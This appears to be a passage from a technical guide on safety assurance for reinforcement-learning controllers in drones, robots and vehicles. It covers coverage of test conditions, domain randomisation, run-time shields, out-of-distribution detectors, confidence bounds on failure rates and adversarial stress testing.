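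The reward had a small penalty for high voltage but none for changing it quickly, and the simulator's equations of motion omitted wheel slip. Xu and Tran later added moderate noise to the simulation and saw the same violent switching, so an easy test in simulation could have prevented the damage to the wheel. They then trained with a filter that smooths the voltage.

Replaying old recordings might not have exposed this error, since a human operator or a conventional controller would rarely switch the motor so fast. To supplement the accuracy requirement, a team can log how quickly the trained policy changes its commands and compare that with how quickly commands change in the recordings used to validate the simulator. If the policy's commands change faster, it relies on a part of the simulator that nobody has checked.

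### Five parameters, 100,000 cells

Measuring coverage requires dividing the operating domain into parts that can be counted. Suppose the team describes each landing by wind speed, gust strength, payload, battery charge and starting distance, and divides each parameter into ten levels, giving $10^5 = 100{,}000$ cells. Each episode falls in one cell, so 500 episodes visit at most 0.5% of the cells. Filling every cell by uniform random sampling would take about 1.2 million episodes on average, because late in the process most episodes land in cells that are already full.

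A weaker measure is within reach. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines $t$-way coverage as the share of valid combinations of $t$ parameter values that appear in the data. For the landing drone, 500 random episodes would give the following results:

| Combinations | Number | Expected share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Single levels | 50 | 100% |
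| Pairs | 1,000 | 99.3% |
| Triples | 10,000 | 39% |
| Sets of four | 50,000 | 4.9% |
| All five | 100,000 | 0.5% |

If the team plans the episodes instead of drawing them at random, 121 are enough to cover every pair. Whether covering pairs is enough depends on the hazards. A drone might cope with any two of strong gusts, a heavy payload and a low battery, but crash when all three coincide.

A large data set does not imply high coverage. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, examined 1.97 million rows of simulation data for a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The rows filled only 6,455 of the operating domain's 192,000 cells, or 3.4%. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, and the analysis listed the empty cells, which engineers can turn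 into new scenarios. Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered if it contains at least one row, and stress that this shows only that the simulations included that condition, not that the system behaved correctly there.

### The choice of parameters as an assumption

Counting cells in the raw sensor readings is impractical, although it would avoid having to choose parameters. The delivery vehicle of Imrie and colleagues has 48 range readings. Even with only two levels per reading, "near" and "far", there are $2^{48}$ cells, or about 280 trillion. The vehicle's planned training contains at most 250,000 timesteps, enough to visit less than one cell in a billion. Many of the cells are also impossible, since the single goal cannot be near the vehicle on opposite sides at once. Nobody knows how many possible cells remain, so the percentage visited would mean little.

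Coverage also depends on the size of the cells. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) reports state coverage with 5, 10 and 100 bins per dimension. In a ten-dimensional state space, 5 bins per dimension would give about 10 million cells, and 100 bins would give $10^{20}$. Some criteria for reinforcement learning, described in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), measure the share of states and actions covered only within the ranges explored in training. A test can score 100% on such a measure even if the training never included wind.

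The team therefore has to choose a few scenario parameters, and the coverage claim holds only if nothing else affects safety much. In the collision-avoidance study, Stefani and colleagues reduced the full grid from 55 million cells to 192,000 by ignoring the system's previous advice and holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed. Even full coverage of the smaller grid would provide no evidence about encounters in which that aircraft climbs or descends.

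They then removed another 60% of the cells by physical reasoning. If the aircraft will pass each other in 10 seconds and one can climb at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, it can close a gap of only 533 feet, so gaps larger than that plus a 100-foot margin need no testing. This exclusion is sound as long as the limit on climb rate holds. They also excluded every case in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which is harder to defend because a pilot who is descending away from the other aircraft may start to climb.

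The safety case should list these choices as assumptions and support each one. Every hazard in the hazard analysis should correspond to at least one parameter, or the safety case should explain why it doesn't. The team can also run many episodes in one cell while varying conditions that are not among the parameters, such as rotor wear. If the policy lands safely with new rotors but crashes with worn ones, rotor wear is a missing parameter.

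### Uniform randomisation

Developers most often widen training by domain randomisation, which means drawing the simulator's settings at random for each episode, usually uniformly within a range. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured its effect on two racing drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers. They estimated about 20 physical parameters for each drone from flight data and trained policies with every parameter fixed or varied by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They also trained one general policy on ranges wide enough to cover both drones. They then tested each policy in three real 12-second flights on its drone and repeated the flights in simulation.

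| Randomisation | Gates passed, 3-inch: simulated | 3-inch: real | 5-inch: simulated | 5-inch: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |
| General policy | 42 | 31 | 53 | 46 |

The policies trained without randomisation did as well as any in simulation but failed on both real drones. Three flights per policy is a small sample, but the gap is far too wide to be luck. Small errors in the estimated parameters were evidently enough to cause the failures.

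The policies failed just as clearly outside their training ranges. In simulation, those trained for one drone crashed in 99.8% to 100% of runs on the other, even with 30% randomisation. The thrust coefficient is 14.3 for the small drone and 27.1 for the large one, so even the 30% ranges do not overlap, which explains the crashes. The small drone's range ends at 18.6 and the large drone's begins at 19.0. The general policy trained on values from 10 to 30 and crashed in 5.4% of simulated runs on the small drone and 1.2% on the large one. This breadth made it slower. In real flights of the small drone, it passed 31 gates, compared with 38 or 39 for the best specialised policy.

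A coverage argument also needs evidence beyond simulator tests, because a simulator that omits an operating condition cannot show whether the policy handles it. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a policy trained and tested without randomisation survived 95% of simulated runs on the easiest terrain, about as many as the randomised policies. On the physical robot, policies trained without randomisation fell immediately because of strong vibrations.

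A policy sometimes works in conditions it never trained on. *SmallSatSim* (2026) trained policies for a simulated free-flying space robot with and without variation in thrust and outside disturbances. Policies trained with the PPO algorithm succeeded in every test either way. With another algorithm, SAC, training with this variation raised the success rate under combined disturbances from 88.0% to 96.6%. When training omits a condition, the policy should therefore be tested there, but it won't necessarily fail.

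Uniform randomisation makes coverage easy to calculate. A region that takes up 1% of the range gets about 1% of the episodes, whatever the policy does. But easy conditions get as many episodes as hard ones, and the corners of the range get very few. In the five-parameter example, the highest levels of wind, gusts and payload would coincide in one episode in a thousand.

### Curricula

Xu and Tran also used a curriculum, which widened the range of the cart's parameters linearly from zero to its full width. When they varied four parameters by up to 10%, the policy trained with this curriculum swung the pendulum up in all 100 undisturbed simulated runs, while the policy trained without it never did.

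Success in simulation again did not reliably predict success on the hardware. Only one of the policies Xu and Tran trained with smoothing worked on the real cart. It had trained with three motor parameters varied by up to 5%. Two policies trained with a curriculum and wider randomisation had also succeeded in every undisturbed simulated run, and in 88% of simulated runs with severe disturbances, but they failed in the laboratory. Xu and Tran suggest that the wider ranges were unrealistic. They changed the number of parameters and the width of the ranges together, so the experiment can't show which change caused the failures, but it does show that a wider range is not automatically better evidence.

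A curriculum makes coverage harder to calculate because the policy does not train on the final range throughout. If the range widens linearly from zero to 5% over 100 episodes, the policy meets no deviation above 4% in the first 80. The team should use the training log to count the episodes at each level of deviation. If the curriculum replaces easy conditions instead of adding to them, the team should also check that the final policy can still handle the easy ones.

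### Sampling where the policy fails

Developers can also focus training on conditions that the current policy handles badly. In the extreme version, an adversary always picks the worst case, but that may be one that no policy could survive. An example from So and colleagues is a car entering a snowstorm too fast to keep its grip. Training on such cases teaches the policy nothing, and it may not learn to drive in good weather either.

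The Feasibility-Guided Exploration method keeps a record of every condition that some version of the policy has survived. A classifier uses this record to predict which other conditions are survivable. The method then draws 88% of its starting conditions from those the classifier has not yet labelled survivable, 10% from survivable conditions in which the current policy does badly, and 2% from the original distribution. On simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft, it covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best existing method.

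So and colleagues compare each method with uniform randomisation on two measures. Coverage gain is the share of conditions a method solves, out of those that at least one method solved but uniform randomisation never did. Coverage loss is the share a method fails, out of those that uniform randomisation solved in at least one training run. The adversarial method had the second-highest gain in three of five tasks but consistently had the highest loss. A safety team that switches to failure-directed sampling should therefore retest the easy conditions as well as the hard ones.

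With this kind of sampling, how often each condition occurs depends on where the policy fails, so it can no longer be predicted from the training plan. Only about ten of 500 episodes would come from the original distribution. The coverage claim has to be based entirely on the log.

The safety rates that So and colleagues report also leave out every condition that no method survived. Some of these conditions may be impossible to survive. For example, a car closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 metres per second, on ice that limits its braking to 2 metres per second squared, needs 100 metres to avoid a collision if it cannot steer around, so no policy can help if the gap is 60 metres. Other conditions may only be unsolved. One safe run in a simulator without randomness proves that a condition is survivable, but repeated crashes do not prove that it is impossible to survive. The team therefore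 has to find a physical reason for each unsolved condition, like the braking distance, or record a gap in the policy. Either way, it has to exclude the condition from the operating domain or use another part of the system to prevent it, such as a speed limiter for icy roads.

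## Keeping the system safe during exploration and in service

A speed limiter for icy roads protects a vehicle whatever its policy does. Such safeguards matter most while a policy is still learning, because many of its actions are bad, and in service, where it may meet conditions that were missing from its training. The claims that an assurance argument must support about these safeguards depend on where the policy learns.

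### Learning in simulation, on hardware and in service

If all the learning takes place in a simulator, crashes during training do no physical damage, so the assurance argument needs no claim about exploration. The team has to show that the frozen policy in service is the one it tested. If a safeguard corrected the policy's actions during training, the team also has to show either that the same safeguard runs in service or that the policy is safe without it.

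Some developers then fine-tune the policy on the real machine. The learning algorithm randomly varies the policy's actions, and any update can make the policy worse. Tests of the starting policy are therefore not enough, and the assurance argument also has to cover the random variations and every intermediate version. Developers can reduce the possible harm by fencing off the test area, capping the speed or tethering a drone. After fine-tuning, they have to test the final policy afresh. Learning entirely on hardware is rarely practical. For *CRAX*, a benchmark of methods for learning under safety constraints, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each policy for 500 million simulated timesteps. One real robot making ten decisions per second would need about 19 months of continuous operation to complete that many.

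When a policy keeps learning in service, no fence separates the system from its surroundings. A policy that updates once a minute goes through 1,440 versions a day. Showing that one version's breach rate is below 1% takes 299 missions without a breach, so testing every version would take about 430,000 missions a day. The argument therefore has to rest on something that holds for every policy the algorithm could produce.

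### Why constrained learners break limits first

Penalties can't provide this, because a penalty changes the policy only after the policy has incurred it. Constrained MDPs add a delay. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the multiplier that sets the penalty is in effect a running total of past excess cost. If it starts at zero, nothing discourages violations until the cost has exceeded the limit. The multiplier then rises for as long as the cost is too high, so it peaks just as the policy starts to comply. The policy can then become overcautious, which lowers the multiplier, and the cost may climb back over the limit.

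Zhang and colleagues measured violations during training on two simulated driving tasks. They compared the standard multiplier with their own update rule, which estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them.

| Learning algorithm | CarPush: standard | CarPush: new rule | RacecarGoal: standard | RacecarGoal: new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% | 42% | 81% | 47% |
| TRPO | 55% | 29% | 64% | 34% |
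| DDPG | 66% | 47% | 71% | 68% |
| TD3 | 81% | 41% | 75% | 71% |

Even the lowest violation rate is 29%. The constraint limits total cost, so a violation means the total exceeded the limit, not necessarily that the system crashed. The new rule also allows some violations by design, because it replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If the cost is steady at first, the target after time $t$ still permits a share $(1+ct)e^{-ct}$ of the original excess, where $c$ sets how fast the target falls. That share is about 41% at $t = 2/c$.

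Violations do not always stop when training ends. On a simulated swimming robot, Zhang and colleagues' final policies still had violation rates of 12% to 38%. Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25. By that measure, training with a fixed penalty produced safe policies in seven of eight tasks at the easiest level but only two at the hardest. PPO with a multiplier met the limit in 96% of cases across all levels but did not earn high rewards.

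### Checking an action before it happens

A shield checks each action before the machine carries it out. Suppose a delivery robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared and chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. (The numbers are illustrative.) From this speed it needs 2 metres to stop. If the policy proposes to keep the speed constant, the robot will cover another 0.2 metres before the shield can intervene again, so the distance $d$ to the wall has to satisfy

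$$d \;\ge\; v\,\Delta t + \frac{v^2}{2b} \;=\; 0.2 + 2.0 \;=\; 2.2 \text{ metres}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the timestep and $b$ the braking rate. Accelerating at 1 metre per second squared for one timestep requires 2.41 metres, because the robot covers slightly more ground and ends up faster. At a distance of 2.3 metres, the shield would let the robot keep its speed but not accelerate.

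It is not enough to check that the robot hasn't hit anything yet. Half a metre from the wall at 2 metres per second, it has broken no rule, but no action can save it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, therefore distinguish the admissible set, which contains every state that satisfies the safety constraints, from a smaller safe set, from which some controller can go on satisfying them. The shield keeps the robot in the safe set by repeating four steps:

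1. Read the state and the action that the policy proposes.
2. Predict the state at the next timestep if the machine carries out that action.
3. Check whether the predicted state is in the safe set.
4. Pass the action on if it is, and otherwise substitute the action of a backup controller, which here means full braking.

If the robot starts in the safe set and the predictions are right, full braking can always stop it in time, because the shield accepts an action only if full braking will still work afterward. The robot therefore never hits the wall, whatever the policy proposes.

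A formula describes the safe set in this example. For more complicated machines, the shield can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and look for violations. Hamilton and colleagues did this for a pendulum that had to stay within about one radian of upright, simulating up to 100 timesteps, or five seconds. Such a simulation shows only that the backup controller avoids violations during the simulated period, unless the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

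The guarantee also depends on the braking rate. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres to stop, and the shield should require 2.7 metres. A shield that still assumes 1 metre per second squared lets the robot keep its speed when it is 2.2 metres from the wall. One timestep later, the robot begins to brake with 2 metres left. It hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second, even though the shield has worked as designed.

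A shield that waits until the last safe moment has to brake hard. A filter based on a barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. The designers choose a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, such as $h = d - v^2/2b$ for the robot. The filter then limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot{h} \ge -\kappa h, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad u \le b\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right)$$

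Here $u$ is the robot's acceleration and $\kappa$ sets how early the filter acts. With $\kappa$ at 1 per second and a speed of 2 metres per second, the robot may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared when it is 6 metres from the wall. At 4 metres it may not speed up, at 3 metres it has to brake at half its full rate, and at 2 metres it has to brake fully. The filter applies the permitted action closest to the policy's output. The formula assumes continuous correction, so a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin. The formula also depends on the braking rate $b$, so an error in $b$ undermines it in the same way.

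### Learning inside a verified set of actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) presents Justified Speculative Control, which bases its run-time check of actions on a computer-checked proof. A theorem prover first verifies that a set of control choices is safe for a mathematical model of the machine. Software then derives two run-time monitors from the verified model. The controller monitor tests whether an action is among the verified choices, and the model monitor tests whether the last observed movement fits the model. The learning algorithm may choose only verified actions as long as the movement fits. Otherwise it may choose any action, because the proof no longer justifies the restriction.

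Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state reached during learning is safe, whichever learning algorithm the developers use. They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. The condition for letting the car close the gap has the same form as the braking calculation above. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. It never crashed, but from 96% of those states it fell so far behind that it lost the car it was following. A policy trained by ordinary Q-learning, a basic algorithm that stores an estimated return for every state and action, crashed from 10,492 of the same states.

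In a further experiment, a random disturbance that the model did not allow for shifted the cars' relative position by two units with a probability of 5%. The policies trained with Justified Speculative Control then crashed from between three and seven starting states. When the probability was 50%, they crashed from 41 starting states, or 34 if the learner was rewarded for returning to conditions that fit the model. The theorem does not apply in these experiments. A safety team may also be reluctant to let a learner choose actions freely when the machine stops behaving as expected. Handing control to a cautious backup would often be wiser, though the original proof would not cover that either.

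### One stability certificate for 81 controllers

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, restrict the learner so that no run-time filter is necessary under their assumptions. Their policy does not command the motors. Every 0.1 seconds, it picks one of 81 conventional feedback controllers that bring a drone to a hovering position. All 81 share a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of how far the drone is from where it should be:

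$$V(z) = z^{\top} P z, \qquad A_i^{\top} P + P A_i \preceq -Q \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 81$$

The vector $z$ holds the tracking errors, $A_i$ describes how they change under controller $i$, and $P$ and $Q$ are positive definite matrices shared by all controllers. The inequality means that $V$ shrinks under each controller, apart from a bounded effect of changes in the planned path. If $V$ starts below a suitable threshold, it stays there however the policy switches between controllers, even at random during exploration.

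Switching between stable controllers can make a system unstable, so checking controllers one at a time does not establish that the system will remain stable when it switches between them. Tsai and colleagues found a common certificate for one library of controllers. The same calculation found none for a second library of 81 controllers, although each was stable on its own. In simulation, a policy trained on either library was safe under ideal conditions. With a sensor delay of 60 milliseconds, the policy with the certified library was still safe in every run, while the other was safe in only 2% of runs.

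That result is encouraging but lies outside the guarantee, which excludes delays, model errors and motors at their limits. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe. The certificate also covers only the tracking errors, so it is no evidence that the drone will avoid a tree in its path.

### Policies that come to depend on a filter

A policy that trains behind a filter gets little practice in the states the filter blocks. To find out whether this matters, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies on a pendulum and two spacecraft-docking tasks, using ten random seeds for each set-up, and tested them with the filter on and off. The table shows the docking results for PPO with a shield that simulates its backup controller.

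| Task | Penalty for each intervention | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Whether a policy came to depend on the filter varied with the random seed. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Policies trained with a penalty for violations but no filter were consistently among the best when tested without a filter. Hamilton and colleagues therefore recommend training with a filter, and penalising its interventions, only if exploration itself has to be safe. A team that trains in simulation can usually do without a filter until deployment.

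A filter can also improve the policy. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that disabling the safeguard and its penalty roughly doubled a measure of how far a simulated cart-pole strayed from its target state, and tripled it for a quadrotor. In a variant of the pendulum task, however, the safeguard overrode the policy in 80.6% of timesteps, so evidence about that system's safety would mainly be evidence about its backup controller. A safety case should therefore report how often the filter intervenes and include test results with the filter on and off.

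### Handing over control in service

In service, a monitor can pass control from the policy to a simpler controller that performs worse but that engineers understand better. The argument then has to show that the monitor reacts in time, that the backup can recover from any state in which it may take over, and that control returns safely to the policy. The return is easy to overlook, but a deterministic frozen policy that regains control in the state where it lost it will output the same action again, and control may then switch rapidly between the two controllers.

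The backup can also be a person. In April 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA announced that learned controllers had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Pilots on board could disable the learned software, and DARPA reported that they never had to do so during the dogfights. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Even if all 21 had been dogfights with identical software, a record without interventions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with pilots having to intervene on up to 13% of flights. Because the software kept changing, the flights are even weaker evidence about any one version, but the pilots could take over from every version.

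### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A shield checks for dangers that its designers have modelled. To catch other dangers, developers can add an out-of-distribution detector, which raises an alarm when conditions no longer resemble those in training. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested three such detectors on a simulated robot arm that moves a box to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal runs. The researchers then introduced five changes, such as a larger box, a heavier one and one that slid across the table, and counted how often the arm dropped the object.

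The detectors did well by the usual measure, averaging about 0.9 for the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a disturbed timestep higher than a normal one. To prevent a drop, though, an alarm has to come early enough for a fallback to work. Haider and colleagues found this deadline by rerunning each failure and freezing the arm earlier and earlier until the drop no longer happened. The detectors caught only 52% to 65% of the cases by the deadline on average. They also raised alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases that required no intervention, because a change in conditions is often harmless.

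False alarms also add up over a run. Haider and colleagues set each threshold so that 1% of normal timesteps would exceed it. If the timesteps were independent, about 40% of normal 50-step runs would contain at least one false alarm.

More recent detectors have not solved the timing problem. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated moon lander. The one that best separated faulty from normal timesteps, a learned model of the lander's dynamics, took an average of 272 timesteps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began. Its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data, which suppresses false alarms but delays real ones. The fastest detector took 49 timesteps on average. Another detector's score fell from a seemingly excellent 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than chance, when faulty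 and normal runs were compared at the same timestep, because its output rose as a run went on, with or without a fault.

Delayed observations were among the hardest faults to detect, and the best detector for them took an average of 323 timesteps to raise an alarm. Every policy in the multicopter study also failed under delay. A team should therefore measure delay directly by time-stamping every sensor message, rather than rely on a learned detector to infer it.

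Another approach is to train several policies and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. But well-trained policies also disagree when several actions are equally good, as when a drone can pass a mast on either side. Eilers, Burton and colleagues corrected for this in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (2023) by subtracting the disagreement that the policies show in the most similar familiar situation. In a test world of 100 squares containing one obstacle of an unfamiliar type, the probability of a hazard was 4.2% without a monitor. Monitoring plain disagreement reduced it to 0.39% and the corrected version to 0.25%, each with false alarms about 11% of the time.

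Eilers and colleagues use these figures in an assurance argument. If the requirement were a hazard probability below 0.3%, plain disagreement would fail and the corrected version would pass. However, they found the similar situation by replacing the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one, so the monitor needed information about which object was unfamiliar. They leave finding such a match in realistic settings to future work.

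### Logging whole sequences

Safeguards also produce evidence if their actions are recorded. For each timestep, the log should contain the state, the policy's proposed action, the action the machine carried out, the component in control, and the remaining safety margin, such as $h$ for the braking robot. Without the proposed action, an engineer cannot tell whether the policy behaves well or the filter keeps correcting it.

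The log has to cover the period before the alarm. In the robot-arm study, the fallback had to start 10 to 20 timesteps before the drop on average, depending on the disturbance, so a log of only the last few actions would often miss the cause. Engineers can also track the intervention rate over time. If it doubles in a month although the policy is frozen, something in the machine, its surroundings or its use has changed. The distinction between proposed and executed actions also matters for training if the policy is still learning, because an algorithm that pairs the policy's proposed action with the result of the filter's action will credit the proposal with preventing the failure.

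### Resting the argument on the safeguard

Some engineers conclude that the safety case should concentrate on the safeguard. Haider and colleagues cite a 2019 architecture from Biondi and colleagues, who claimed that only the recovery system would need certification if a monitor decided whether the learned component or a safe fallback was in control. This approach is attractive because a policy is a neural network that changes with every retraining, while the braking shield is one inequality that an engineer can check by hand. If the shield's assumptions hold, it protects the system whether the policy is good or bad, so that part of the argument remains valid after every update. This is also the only kind of argument that suits a policy that learns in service. The advantage is smaller for a safeguard that sometimes misses a danger, because the policy affects how often the situations it misses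 arise.

The most general objection is that the model may be wrong. The team can design for the worst braking it has measured, with worn brakes on a wet floor, but it then has to show that braking in service will not be worse. Fulton and Platzer's model monitor would detect weak brakes only once the robot brakes, which may be too late. A short braking test in open space at the start of each shift would detect them earlier.

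Some systems, such as an aeroplane in flight, also have no state in which it is safe to stop. In the robot-arm study, freezing the arm early enough could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops with the sliding box, presumably because the box kept moving, compared with 124 of the 130 drops caused by the other four changes. Even Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle cannot rely on stopping, because if it stops in an unsafe zone it keeps using up its 20 permitted timesteps. If driving out of a zone takes 6 timesteps, a shield would have to turn the vehicle round after 14.

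Safety margins also reduce performance. With 2.5 metres of clear space ahead, the braking robot could drive at 2.1 metres per second if the shield assumed the full braking rate, but only at 1.9 if it assumed the lower one. A 10% loss may be acceptable. The loss can be much larger, as with the car-following policy that lost the leading car from 96% of its starting states, though a better learning algorithm might have performed better under the same restrictions.

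The team can therefore base its claims about a hazard on a safeguard if it has measured the physics and tested a fallback. For the delivery vehicle, these claims might include the limit on collisions. But no shield can make the vehicle reach its goal in 60% of missions, so evidence for that requirement has to come from the policy's own performance.

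## Testing the policy and searching for its failures

Trials of a frozen policy are a statistical sample of its performance. They support a claim about how often the policy fails, but only under the mix of conditions the testers sampled, and with a margin of error that depends on the number of trials.

### How many clean missions a claim needs

Suppose each mission fails with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ missions all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on $p$ that a clean record supports at 95% confidence:

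$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, a team needs about 30,000 missions without a failure to support a failure probability below one in 10,000. If one mission fails, the total rises to about 47,400. For a drone that makes ten-minute flights, 30,000 missions take 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months of continuous flying. Claims this strong therefore usually rest on simulation.

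If $k$ of the $n$ missions fail, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

This bound is valid for any number of trials, but the trials must be independent. Suppose 30,000 simulated flights use only 100 recorded days of weather, with 300 flights per day, and outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.1. The flights then provide about as much information as $30{,}000 / (1 + 299 \times 0.1) \approx 970$ independent ones.

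The bound also applies only to the simulator. Physical flights test the real drone but support much weaker claims. After 59 flights without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

### The delivery vehicle's margins

The vehicle's 602 successes in 1,000 internal trials give a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 63%. To establish that the true rate exceeds 60%, the vehicle would have had to succeed about 626 times. How many trials the team should plan depends on how far above 60% the true rate is:

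| True success rate | Trials needed for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 60% |
|---|---|
| 61% | 14,800 |
| 63% | 1,600 |
| 65% | 580 |

If the true rate is close to the measured 60.2%, even 14,800 trials would probably not be enough, and improving the policy would be a better use of the team's time.

Near the obstacle, the vehicle collided in 19 of 250 trials, or 7.6%. If the true rate were 10%, there would be a 12% chance of seeing 19 or fewer collisions. The upper bound at 95% confidence is 11%, so these trials do not show that the rate is below the 10% limit. Showing that would have required 16 or fewer collisions in the 250 trials. If the true rate is 7.6%, about 890 trials would give the verifiers an 80% chance of confirming the limit. With random starts, the vehicle collided in 27 of 500 trials. The upper bound is then 7.4%, which supports the claim that the rate is below the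 limit.

The verdict also depends on who has the burden of proof. If a vehicle passed unless tests proved a violation, a team could improve its chances of passing by running fewer trials. A safety case should therefore require the trials to show compliance.

### Searching for failures

Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures because most trials repeat conditions the policy handles well. A directed search looks for conditions in which the policy fails.

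Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe in detail, trains an adversary to look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. At each timestep the adversary chooses a disturbance $x$, such as a gust or another pilot's manoeuvre, and receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

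Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is how far the run was from a failure and $p(x \mid s)$ is how likely disturbance $x$ is in state $s$. The distance guides the adversary towards a failure. The logarithms add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence, so the most likely failure gets the highest reward. Without the likelihood term, the adversary might keep finding crashes that no controller could prevent.

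Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. From 100 starting situations with two aircraft, it found 18 near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In some encounters with three aircraft, the system gave all three the same climb rate, so they converged without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

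The method needs no access to the system's internals, so it works equally well on a learned policy. In a variant that may be useful after retraining, the adversary looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. It found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision, and 39 on which only its predecessor did.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) uses a simpler search to test a car's learned J-turn, in which the car reverses at speed and spins round to face the other way. Physical failures tend to occur at the limits of the parameters, such as the highest reverse speed, so the search begins there and moves inward. To check the search's results, the experimenters also ran all 1,152 trials on a grid, which is feasible only with a few parameters.

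A third approach is to learn from failures during training. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid whose final policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after only 300,000 episodes of training. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding a fall. The researchers trained a network to predict falls from the starting pose, using data from earlier versions of the policy, which fell more often. They then drew many starting poses, ran the one with the highest predicted risk and repeated this until the humanoid fell. The median search took 33 episodes. For a simulated racing car, it took 5, compared with about 1,000 for random testing.

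The predictor works only if the final policy fails in ways related to how its predecessors failed. When Uesato and colleagues instead replayed the starting poses that had caused falls in training, one of the five humanoid policies they tested survived them all. Random testing showed that this policy could still fall.

Finding a failure proves that the policy can fail, and engineers can replay the run to find out why. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In the 82 two-aircraft situations where the adversary found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the adversary had missed one.

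### From a biased search to a failure rate

Each of the 100 searches tried up to 2,000 simulated flights from a starting situation that was already likely to lead to a near collision, so the 18 near collisions they found do not mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters. Similarly, the 33 humanoid episodes were selected, so one fall among them does not mean that the humanoid falls 3% of the time.

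Testers can recover a failure rate if they know how much more often their search sampled each condition than it occurs in service. This technique is importance sampling. If condition $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in service and $q(x)$ in the tests, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, F_i$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. As an illustration, suppose 1% of a drone's landings take place in strong gusts, but the team runs 500 of its 1,000 tests in gusts and 500 in calm air. The drone fails 50 times in gusts and never in calm air. The raw failure rate is 5%. Each gust test has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the estimated rate in service is $50 \times 0.02 / 1{,}000$, or 0.1%.

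Each test in calm air has a weight of $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$, so one failure there would have tripled the estimate. By the rule of three, 500 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% in calm air, six times the estimate for all landings. Ordinary conditions therefore still need to be tested when the results are reweighted.

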